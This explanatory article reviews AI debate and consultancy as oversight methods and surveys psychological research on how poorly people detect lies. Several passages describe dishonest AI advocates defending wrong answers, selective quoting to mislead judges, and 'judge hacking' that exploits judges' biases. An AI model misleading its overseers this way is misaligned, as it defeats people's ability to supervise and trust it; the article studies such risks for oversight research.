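# Can human judges detect a dishonest AI advocate?

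## The judge's task when one AI advocate may be lying

Debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides which answer is right. At least one of them is normally wrong, so the method works only if the judge can avoid being misled by a skilled advocate for a wrong answer. Psychologists have studied for over a century how well people detect lies told by other people, but most experiments in which people judge debates date from the 2020s.

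Developers train AI models by asking people which outputs they prefer and pushing the model towards those outputs. This goes wrong when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists further reasons why a rater may fail. A malpractice question may require more medicine and law than the rater knows, designing a transit system may require more computation than anyone can do in their head, and bias may distort the rater's answer even when they know enough. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches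 a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. This creates a need for scalable oversight, the general name for methods by which people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from the observation that a person who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once somebody points it out. The alleged flaw may itself be bogus, though, and the person may need help to see that as well. Their proposal was to let two systems go on criticising each other until they reach a point that the person can settle. The simplest version goes like this:

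1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each system states an answer.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so training pushes each system to raise its own chance of winning.

Only training requires the debates. Afterwards a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2.

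In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until the first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has changed sides twice, each time because of a fact that the judge did not know but could weigh once a system stated it. The debate leaves out nearly everything else that could be said about the two places. If both systems are good at picking their strongest line of argument, a single line is evidence of how the other lines would have ended.

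The scheme depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not in others. A counting example illustrates their theoretical case for it. Suppose a system gives a false figure for how many prime numbers there are below a billion. It must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent points to that half. The system must then split that half in the same way. After about thirty splits, the dispute is over a single number, and the judge can catch the lie by testing whether that number is prime, without counting the primes.

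The general version of this argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The judge, H, can carry out any reasonably short calculation. If one system offers an answer x to a question q and H checks it, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". These make up NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Letting an opponent give any reply y changes the form to "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which covers harder problems. With enough rounds, the debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. "AI safety via debate" presents this only as an analogy, and human judges, unlike H, make mistakes.

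"AI Safety via Debate" tested an image classifier, rather than a person, as the judge. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

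### One advocate instead of two

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to a debate. The judge sees the same two answers as in a debate but talks to only one expert, the consultant, who is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The judge can question the consultant and decides when to stop. In their version, the consultant could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the amount of argument per round was the same in both settings.

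In consultancy, a judge hears from one AI expert, who must defend a wrong answer half the time. The setup was designed as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a person also deals with one expert who may be unreliable. It is harsher than ordinary use, because an ordinary model does not set out to do this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the forced false advocacy as a handicap for consultancy, its baseline, so a win for debate over consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than it may look.

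Consultancy isolates a problem with relying on any lone expert, which is that a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the expert is hiding it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that consultants arguing for the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and left out passages that would have refuted it. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to produce the missing passages.

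Both procedures can involve a dishonest advocate, a system that argues for an answer it has reason to think false. In the original proposal, no system has to be dishonest, because the systems choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually create a dishonest advocate by assigning a system a wrong answer to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for instance, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) made their models argue for the right answer exactly half the time.

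### False statements, insincere speakers and right answers

A judge in this position could be trying to spot a false statement, spot a speaker who does not believe what they are saying, or pick the right answer. A judge can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Khan's consultants could mislead with genuine quotations, so a judge who verified every quoted line could still pick the wrong answer. An honest debater can get a detail wrong and still be right overall. A model can also mislead without being insincere. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate highly.

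The purpose of oversight is to reach the right answer, and catching false statements or insincere speakers is useful only when it helps the judge do that. But lie-detection research mostly measures whether people can spot the insincere speaker. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) describes the usual experiment, in which a judge watches or reads a series of statements, typically half of them lies, and labels each one "lie" or "truth".

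Two numbers summarise how the judge does. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the judge separates lies from truths. Response bias, written c, is the judge's lean towards one of the labels, whatever their ability to separate the two. Call it a hit when the judge labels a lie a lie, and a false alarm when the judge labels a truth a lie. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

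where "hits" and "false alarms" stand for the rates of each, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell lies from truths at all. A positive c means a lean towards "truth", which psychologists call truth bias.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes a worked example with a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. In lie detection, these rates would describe a suspicious person, who catches 93% of lies but also calls 31% of true statements lies. A trusting person with 69% hits and 7% false alarms has z values of 0.5 and −1.5, which give the same d′ of 2 but a c of +0.5. If half the statements are lies, both people are right 81% of the time. If only one in ten is a lie,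 the trusting person is right 91% of the time and the suspicious person 72%, even though they are equally good at telling lies from truths. The percentage of correct verdicts can therefore mislead when it is reported alone.

Real groups can differ in the same way. Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021), in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, showed 119 people videos of pleas for the return of a missing relative. Half the speakers had murdered the relative. Older and younger viewers did not differ significantly in sensitivity, but the older viewers were much more inclined to believe the speakers, with an average c of 0.44, compared with 0.12 for the younger viewers.

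Debate changes the judge's task. To label statements one at a time, a judge needs a threshold for how much suspicion is enough, and response bias describes where the judge sets it. Choosing between two contradictory answers is closer to what Stanislaw and Todorov call a forced choice, where the judge compares the options and needs no threshold. A general tendency to believe people does not favour either of two speakers who contradict each other, although a prior opinion about the question still can.

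Seeing one lie and one truth side by side helps a judge only slightly if the judge's sensitivity is low. Under the standard assumptions, a judge with sensitivity d′ picks correctly from such a pair with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Zloteanu and Vuorre cite an average accuracy of 54% for judging one statement at a time. An unbiased judge with that accuracy has a d′ of about 0.2 and would get about 56% right with the pair. Any larger benefit from debate has to come from what the debaters do to each other's arguments.

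### Pinning a liar down to one pixel

Irving and Askell describe a small game that shows how this could happen. Two human debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. One debater argues for what the picture shows and the other lies. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles on the picture, but the judge sees only the rectangles, on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the picture, which is the only information in the game that cannot be false.

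In their example, the picture shows a puppy. The honest debater marks a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater answers that an ear at that angle would have a head beside it, and marks the place where the head should be, which shows brick. The liar says the ear is poking out from behind the bricks. Bricks in front of the animal would leave an edge across it, so the honest debater marks a small rectangle where the edge should be and says it is all one colour. The liar gives up. Each new lie had to fit the real picture around it, and each reply shrank the area in dispute, much as halving did in the primes example.

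A pixel can affect the debate even when nobody reveals it. If a debater says that a certain pixel is green and the opponent knows that this is false, the opponent can reveal the pixel and win. Irving and colleagues point out that not revealing it therefore amounts to conceding the claim.

The honest player won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this. A judge could expose a human liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player would do this easily and a human liar would struggle, but a lying AI system might not. They therefore require, among other things, that a useful experiment contain no human "tells", such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to invent a plausible lie. They suggest showing judges finished transcripts. Michael and colleagues, whose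 debates were live, withheld each opening statement until both had arrived, because the dishonest debater often took longer. Tells matter so much here because, once an experimenter has assigned the sides, a judge who identifies the liar also knows which answer is correct.

The judge must also be able to check some facts, either by recognising them as true or by looking them up. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, the judge can't learn from their argument which side came up. The experimenter must know the true answer, the false one must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. Experimenters usually give the debaters this advantage through information asymmetry, which means showing them evidence that the judge cannot see, such as a picture or the full text of a story. This stands in for debaters who reason better than the judge, and Irving and colleagues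 describe it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". A judge who copes well with missing evidence may still fail when an argument is hard to follow.

A judge can also choose the wrong debater without being misled by a tell or a clever lie. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson judging misunderstood the question and so mistook the liar for the honest debater. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

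Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would improve a judge who can follow an argument they could not have thought of, check it for consistency and drop a bias once somebody points it out. But a judge with a strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and then refuse to hear what is wrong with it. Training would reward debaters for exploiting this, which researchers now call judge hacking. Irving and Askell therefore conjectured that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, though they called this only an intuition. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on. The zone between help and harm might also be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much with the question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker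 AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate but mostly did not do the same for weaker language models. That would fit a threshold that people clear and those models do not, though some of the models were already about 85% correct before the debate and had less room to improve.

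## How often people catch lies, and how weak the signs are

People who try to tell lies from truths without help do slightly better than chance. Psychologists have measured this many times, and the main source is a meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pools the results of 206 documents written between 1941 and 2005. In total, 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 people. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each assessed 16 strangers, who spoke for just under a minute each, and half the statements were lies. The meta-analysis excludes experiments in which the judges were trained, told what to look for, given aids such as a polygraph, or already knew the speaker.

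The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. The 54% figure depends partly on the even split between lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined that design choice using the same data.

Bond and DePaulo estimated that, after allowing for luck, accuracy varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Among the 292 groups of judges who gave a simple "lie" or "truth" verdict, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, but such extremes came from groups that made few judgments, where luck has the most influence. In an experiment with more than 10,000 judgments, accuracy was 54.3%.

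### Sensitivity and bias

These percentages are enough to work out the judges' sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). The hit rate is 47%, and since the judges recognised 61% of truths, the false-alarm rate is 39%. On the bell curve, these rates become

z(0.47) = −0.075

z(0.39) = −0.279

and therefore

d′ = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20

c = −½(−0.075 − 0.279) ≈ 0.18

The less rounded rates of 47.55% and 61.34% give a d′ of 0.23. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each of 207 groups and got an average of 0.24. The trusting and suspicious judges in the earlier example had a d′ of 2, roughly ten times as high.

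The judges were biased towards belief, but removing that bias would hardly have made them more accurate in these experiments. With a d′ of 0.24 and an even split of lies and truths, an unbiased judge would be right just under 55% of the time. The judges' main problem was that they could barely tell lies from truths. Their verdicts of "lie" were only slightly more reliable than their verdicts of "truth" (right 56% of the time, compared with 54%).

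Groups of judges also differed more in how suspicious they were than in how much they could see. Where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to misjudge more of the truths, with a correlation of −.53 between accuracy on the two. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.)

Bond and DePaulo objected to the common summary that people can't detect lies. They also measured the average gap between how judges rated truths and how they rated lies, and found it was about 0.4 times the standard deviation among judges. That is larger than around 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This gap is a different measure from d′, so the two numbers differ. It is good evidence that people have some ability to detect lies, but someone judging a single statement still has close to a 50% chance of being right.

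### What the judge sees and hears

Judges do worst with silent video. Across the literature, they averaged 50.5% accuracy with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with sound and video together. In ten direct comparisons, judges who read a transcript also did better than judges who watched silent video. Accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound alone, and sound with video.

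The judge in a debate usually reads text. Not seeing or hearing the speaker probably reduces the judge's accuracy only slightly, although ten comparisons is not many. A newer experiment, *I Told You So!* (2026), found a similar result. Participants judged four lies and four truths as audio, transcripts or audiovisual recordings, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were again better at recognising truths than lies.

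Bond and DePaulo attribute the poor results with silent video to a stereotype that liars look tormented. Without words to consider, judges have little else to go on. But a speaker can look tormented for other reasons, such as fear that nobody will believe them. On silent video, judges believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to care about being convincing and 47% of those who did. How much speakers cared had no significant effect on how truthful they sounded.

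A few other conditions had small effects on accuracy. In experiments that compared the two directly, judges who had seen the speaker before averaged 56%, against 52% for those who had not. Lies were slightly harder to spot when the speaker had time to prepare. Judges who talked to the speaker were not significantly more accurate than those who only watched, but they were more inclined to believe the speaker. This is a reason for caution about consultancy, though few of the conversations in these experiments involved the kind of questioning a determined judge could attempt.

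### Experts, confidence and "wizards"

People who encounter lies at work are not noticeably better at detecting them. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts, such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors, judged the same statements as other people. The two groups were almost equally accurate, with the non-experts slightly ahead. Across the wider literature, experts were more accurate by about one percentage point, but this lead disappeared after adjustment for other differences between the studies. Experts were also more suspicious, accepting 52% of statements as true, compared with 56% for non-experts.

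A judge's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. DePaulo and colleagues (1997), in *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception*, pooled 18 samples and found an average correlation of .04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy. More confident judges tended to believe more of what they heard. People also tend to overestimate their ability to detect lies, according to research reviewed in *Lying about money and game points by men and women* (2024). Asking judges how sure they are would therefore do little to identify which verdicts need rechecking.

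*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covered 247 samples and found that people differ little in their ability to detect lies. Scores on a short test vary partly by luck, so Bond and DePaulo estimated that variation and removed it. The remaining standard deviation in ability was less than one percentage point, and the best judges scored no higher than chance variation would predict. People differed more in how readily they believed others. The verdict depended most on the speaker, because some people seem credible whether they are lying or telling the truth.

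In 2004 the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman described 29 "wizards" of lie detection, whom they had found by testing more than 12,000 people. Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"*, replied that chance could explain the high scores. O'Sullivan answered that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented how the wizards were selected and had ignored some of them.

Picking the top scorers from a large group can make luck look like skill. Suppose that 12,000 people each have a 54% chance of judging any statement correctly, and each takes a test of ten statements. About 240 of them will get at least nine right. If those 240 take another ten-statement test, about 20 will get at least eight right. Those 20 will look exceptional on both tests, although they are no better than anyone else in the group. O'Sullivan and Ekman used different tests, so this calculation doesn't show that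 their wizards were lucky. But a few high scorers from a very large pool are weak evidence of a rare talent unless they keep scoring well on many new statements. The 2008 meta-analysis can't rule out a handful of people with that talent, but it gives an AI developer little reason to expect to find enough of them to judge debates.

### Wrong cues or scarce cues

One explanation for low accuracy is that people look for the wrong cues. If so, teaching them the right ones should help. The other explanation is that liars show only weak signs of lying. In that case, even a judge who knows every valid cue will often be wrong.

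Survey evidence seems to favour the first explanation. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes a study of 58 countries. In 51 of them, the most common belief about liars was that they avert their gaze. Levine (2018), a communication researcher, points out that such beliefs make it easy to sell people courses in reading body language, because the message already sounds true to them.

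*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) pooled 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no relation to lying. Liars did not fidget or look away more than other people, so gaze is almost useless as a sign of lying. Liars did differ slightly in other ways. They tended to speak for less time and in a higher voice, give fewer details, and tell stories that were a little less plausible and less logically ordered.

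But people may be wrong about what they rely on. To find out what drives their verdicts, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments made from uncertain cues. In this model, the judge can't see whether the speaker is lying and has to infer it from cues, which act as the "lens". One set of correlations measures how closely each cue goes with lying, and a second measures how closely each cue goes with the judge's verdict. Comparing the two sets shows whether judges use the cues that go with lying.

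Hartwig and Bond took the first set from the data of DePaulo and colleagues and assembled the second from 153 samples of speakers. In the examples in the table, a positive number means that speakers showed more of the cue when they were lying, or when they were judged to be lying.

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with a verdict of "lie" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives more details | −.20 | −.37 |
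| Seems cooperative | −.32 | −.41 |
| Tells a plausible story | −.11 | −.47 |
| Sounds uncertain | .14 | .43 |
| Averts gaze | .05 | .28 |
| Fidgets with objects | −.02 | .49 |
| Seems competent | −.02 | −.59 |

Judges mostly interpreted cues in the right direction. For example, they were suspicious of speakers who gave few details, and such speakers were in fact a little more likely to be lying. Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly 57 cues correlated with judges' verdicts and with actual lying. The two sets of correlations were correlated at .59, and at .72 when cues were compared within the same studies. Gaze influenced verdicts less than people's own accounts would suggest. Of the 66 cues Hartwig and Bond examined, 30 were more strongly related to the verdict than gaze was.

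Judges did overestimate how closely the cues were related to lying. The average cue had an absolute correlation of .09 with lying and .25 with the judges' verdict. The difference was statistically significant for 22 of the 57 cues, and all 22 were more closely related to the verdict than to lying. After correcting for this general overestimate, only arm movements still stood out.

Competence is the most worrying cue in the table for anyone judging an AI system. How competent a speaker seemed was more strongly related to whether people believed them than any other cue, but it had almost no relation to whether the speaker was honest. The estimate for honesty comes from only three studies, so it may change, but a fluent advocate could benefit if the judge treats competence as a sign of honesty.

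The lens model also allows a direct test of the two explanations. Under a simplifying assumption, accuracy is the product of three factors:

r = R(lying) × R(verdict) × G

Here r is the correlation between verdicts and the truth. R(lying) measures how well a combination of cues predicts whether the speaker is lying. R(verdict) measures how well a combination of cues predicts the judges' verdicts, and is low if judges use cues inconsistently. G measures how closely the two predictions agree, and is low if judges rely on the wrong cues. Hartwig and Bond estimated the first two factors from earlier studies, took r from Bond and DePaulo's work, and solved for G:

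.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Raising one factor at a time to its maximum of 1 shows how much each limits judges. If judges chose their cues perfectly, r would rise only from .21 to about .23. If they used their present cues with perfect consistency, it would reach about .33. If the cues revealed lying perfectly and judges used them as they do now, it would reach about .59. The main limit is therefore the weakness of the cues, followed by judges' inconsistency in using them.

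Studies of other kinds of judgment, such as medical or academic predictions, support this reading. Hartwig and Bond cite a summary of 249 such lens-model studies, in which cues had an average correlation of .80 with the truth and judges had an average accuracy of .56. The judges were no better at choosing cues than people judging lies, but they had much better cues to choose from.

G is the weak point because nobody measured it directly. The equation assumes that the part of lying the cues don't explain is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't explain. Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that this may be false, and calculate that G could be between .73 and .86 if lie detection resembles other kinds of judgment. Even then, choosing cues perfectly would raise r to at most about .27. The case against the wrong-cue explanation still holds, but it is weaker than a G of .93 suggests.

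The cues may be even weaker than these averages suggest. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) used simulations to show that small experiments, few repeat studies and a tendency to publish only striking results could have greatly inflated many reported effects. Levine considers research on cues a "poster child" for psychology's trouble reproducing its findings. He argues that researchers too often search their data for something significant and too rarely check their formulas on new cases. He thinks the number of details is probably the best-documented cue.

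Some newer work places more emphasis on judges' own failings. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), unaided judges were right 46% of the time, while a program trained on statements was right 67% of the time, so the statements must have contained usable information that the judges missed. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot, 2024) likewise links poor performance to judges neglecting statistical evidence and relying too heavily on how they themselves would behave. Both results are compatible with scarce cues, since even the program was wrong a third of the time.

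### Lies that matter to the liar

Critics have long objected that the lies in this research are trivial. Most speakers are students who lie because an experimenter asked them to, and little happens if they fail. The leakage hypothesis, as Hartwig and Bond (2014) call it in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, is that a liar with a lot to lose feels fear or guilt and cannot entirely hide it. If this is right, laboratory experiments underestimate how detectable serious lies are. O'Sullivan and colleagues (2009) even called the near-chance result a "mistaken conclusion".

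Hartwig and Bond tested the objection by measuring how well statistical formulas, rather than people, could detect lies from several cues at once. They gathered 144 samples, containing 26,866 messages from more than 9,000 people. The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of .52 with the truth. That figure is inflated because researchers had fitted each formula to statements they already knew to be true or false. Hartwig and Bond estimated that on new statements the correlation would fall to .42, which corresponds to about 68% accuracy. Using several cues helped only moderately, as the best single cue in a study had an average correlation of .43, compared with .52 for the full set before the correction.

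High stakes did not make lies significantly easier for the formulas to detect. The correlation was .55 for highly motivated speakers, .48 for moderately motivated ones and .54 for those with no special motivation. Strong emotion made no significant difference either, nor did whether the speakers were students. Most of the highly motivated lies were attempts to cover up a crime, usually during a real investigation. Hartwig and Bond suggest that honest people feel the pressure too. An innocent suspect in a police interview has as much reason to be nervous as a guilty one, so nervousness does not distinguish them.

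This reply is persuasive but incomplete. Only 16 of the 144 samples involved high motivation, too few to rule out a modest effect. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis also contained some evidence against the reply. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers were more motivated. That difference disappeared in comparisons across the whole literature. An effect this small seems unlikely to make near-chance judges reliable.

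Even 68% looks optimistic in light of a later study of real, serious lies. In 2012, the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues looked for cues in televised pleas for missing relatives, the kind of material that Gunderson and ten Brinke later showed to viewers. Together, a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language distinguished people who had murdered the relative from genuine pleaders with 90% accuracy. Ten Brinke has since tried the same four cues on new pleas, and they did no better than chance overall, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. Some of the cues reappeared in the new cases and others did not, so the problem may be the particular combination.

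The more serious limitation of these experiments may be that judges lack information people have outside the laboratory, such as what the speaker stands to gain. In most experiments the judge has to decide immediately, from the speaker's words and behaviour alone. Bond and DePaulo note that when researchers asked people how they had discovered lies in real life, few mentioned the speaker's behaviour at the time. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or another person.

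## Truth bias and the share of lies

Bond and DePaulo's judges believed about 57% of the statements they heard, although only half were true. Researchers agree that this truth bias exists but disagree about its cause. The cause matters for debate because it affects whether a judge would stay trusting after being warned that one side is wrong.

### Belief as a default

Levine's explanation is truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe a statement without considering whether it is honest, unless something triggers suspicion. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, give hidden goals, inconsistencies and third-party warnings as examples of triggers. Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, argues that the default usually serves people well, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of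 the time. However, it also makes people easy to fool on the rare occasions when somebody lies.

The theory predicts that, without a trigger, people will catch almost no lies. Levine's (2021) favourite example, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, is the research assistant who poses as a participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the assistant, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, not 54%.

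Asking people to label a statement "lie" or "truth" is itself a trigger, so the judges in most lie-detection experiments have already left the default state. Levine thinks their quick verdicts then depend mainly on demeanour, the overall impression of honesty a speaker gives. Almost everyone correctly judges speakers who seem as honest as they are, and misjudges smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers. Across many speakers, these successes and errors nearly cancel out, which leaves accuracy slightly above chance.

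### Belief as a guess

In *ALIED*, the psychologist Chris Street (2015) disagrees that belief is a default. Street proposes that people combine evidence about the statement, such as how detailed it is, with what they know about the situation, such as "salespeople often lie to me". The weaker the evidence about the statement, the more they rely on the situation. Cues to lying are usually weak and most people usually tell the truth, so "truth" is a sensible guess. If this is right, people who expect lies should lean just as readily towards disbelief.

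Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested this with 80 people. The researchers described players of a trivia game who had all denied cheating. In each training trial, participants saw one cue about a player, such as "higher pitched voice", guessed whether the denial was a lie, and then learned the answer. The players were fictitious, so the researchers could choose how informative each cue was. Depending on the cue, 20% to 80% of the players showing it were honest. After the training, the researchers told some participants that the game was easy, so most of the denials were honest, and told the others that it was hard, so most of the denials were lies.

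Some cues were uninformative, because half the players who showed them were honest. With these cues, participants who thought the game was easy believed 67% of the denials, and those who thought it was hard believed 41%. What they had heard about the game mattered less when the cue was more informative, as Street's account predicts.

The experiment shows that a lean towards belief can turn into a lean towards disbelief, but it doesn't refute truth-default theory. Participants read the names of cues on a screen and never heard anyone speak. Levine could also argue that being told most players had lied was a trigger. Street replies that the theory is hard to test because its list of triggers is open-ended, so a defender can attribute any verdict of "lie" to a trigger after the event.

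Evidence about effort separates the two accounts better. If people believe by default, disbelief should take more time or thought. Street reviews several experiments in which it did not. In one, suspicious judges gave "lie" verdicts about as often when distracted by a second task as when they could concentrate. Truth bias also shrank when judges could answer "unsure", which suggests some "truth" verdicts had been guesses. *The Source of the Truth Bias* found no link between the decline in truth bias and the time judges had to think. In its fourth experiment, the bias depended on whether the statement seemed internally consistent.

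A 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues is hard to reconcile with Street's account. In the experiment, a speaker's incentive to lie perfectly predicted whether the speaker was lying, and judges who knew only the incentive were almost always right. When judges could also observe the speaker's behaviour, their accuracy fell to just under 80%. People who adapted well to the available evidence would have ignored the behaviour. Street acknowledges that the account doesn't explain how people combine several pieces of evidence about the same statement.

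The two researchers have since compared their theories in a joint paper, *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024). Levine's best examples are of people who never consider that someone might be lying, while Street's experiments show how people decide once they have considered it. The judge in a debate already knows that at least one side is probably wrong, so Street's theory is more relevant to the final verdict. Levine's is more relevant to the many smaller claims that nobody has questioned.

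### How the share of lies changes accuracy

Truth bias makes people more accurate on truths than on lies, which Levine and colleagues call the veracity effect. It means that a judge's overall accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are in fact lies. If q is that share, then with Bond and DePaulo's figures

accuracy = (1 − q) × 0.61 + q × 0.47

| Share of lies (q) | Correct on truths | Correct on lies | Overall accuracy |
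|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.549 | 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.305 | 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.235 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.061 | 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.423 | 48% |

The judge is equally good at telling lies from truths in every row. Levine therefore warns in *Deception and Deception Detection* that accuracy measured at one base rate doesn't carry over to another. The same concern motivated *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, in which Levine and Kim Serota reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the use of equal numbers of lies and truths in almost every study.

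The formula assumes that judges stay equally trusting when the share of lies changes. Levine and colleagues formally tested the formula in 2006 and found the straight-line relationship it predicts. Street would expect the line to slope the other way for judges who believe that most speakers are lying, because they would be most accurate when lies are common.

An AI judge has shown this reversed pattern. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had an older Google model, gemini-1.5-flash, judge whether people were lying. In one experiment, according to MSUToday (2025), the model was right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. By the same formula, its accuracy would be 79% if nine in ten statements were lies and 26% if one in ten were.

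Another problem is that most accusations will be false when lies are rare. Suppose 1 statement in 100 is a lie, and someone as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges assesses 10,000 statements. They will catch 47 of the 100 lies, but they will also call 39% of the 9,900 truths lies, which is 3,861 false accusations. Only 47 of the 3,908 statements they judge to be lies, or about 1.2%, are lies. Their verdict hardly changes the odds that a statement is a lie, because they are only 1.2 times as likely to say "lie" about a lie as about a truth.

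Somebody who believed all 10,000 statements would be right 99% of the time, compared with 61% for this judge. Believing everything would maximise accuracy even if one statement in ten were a lie. "Lie" would be the better guess only if the evidence were more than nine times as likely to come from a liar as from an honest speaker, and with a d′ of 0.2, almost no statement provides evidence that strong. This supports the view that truth bias is sensible, and even suggests that the judges in these experiments were too suspicious for everyday life. It is less reassuring for oversight, because a supervisor who believes everything will usually be right about an AI system that rarely lies, but will miss a lie about something important.

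### What a warning changes

Most of the evidence suggests that warning judges about possible lies shifts their response bias rather than raising their sensitivity.

In 1990, Steve McCornack and Levine warned people that they might hear lies. This reduced truth bias, but even the most suspicious group still leaned towards belief. Rachel Kim and Levine repeated the experiment in 2011. Suspicion made people more accurate on lies and less accurate on truths, and the two changes cancelled out.

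A shift in bias alone can still raise or lower accuracy, depending on the share of lies. If a warning exactly reversed the lean of Bond and DePaulo's judges and left d′ unchanged, they would recognise 61% of lies and 47% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, their accuracy would stay at 54%. If only one statement in ten were a lie, it would fall from 60% to 48%, and if nine in ten were lies, it would rise from 48% to 60%.

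Stel and colleagues (2020) reported that people in a distrustful state rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. They attributed this partly to greater reliance on false beliefs about cues. Levine objects that cues such as gaze are nearly useless rather than strongly misleading, so relying on them should lower accuracy only to chance. He suspects that the speakers were unusual, since most experiments use only a few. His suspicion seems reasonable, given that the effect is so large and hundreds of other results point the other way.

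Generally distrustful people don't seem to be better at detecting lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication study in which more trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no better or worse at distinguishing lies from truths.

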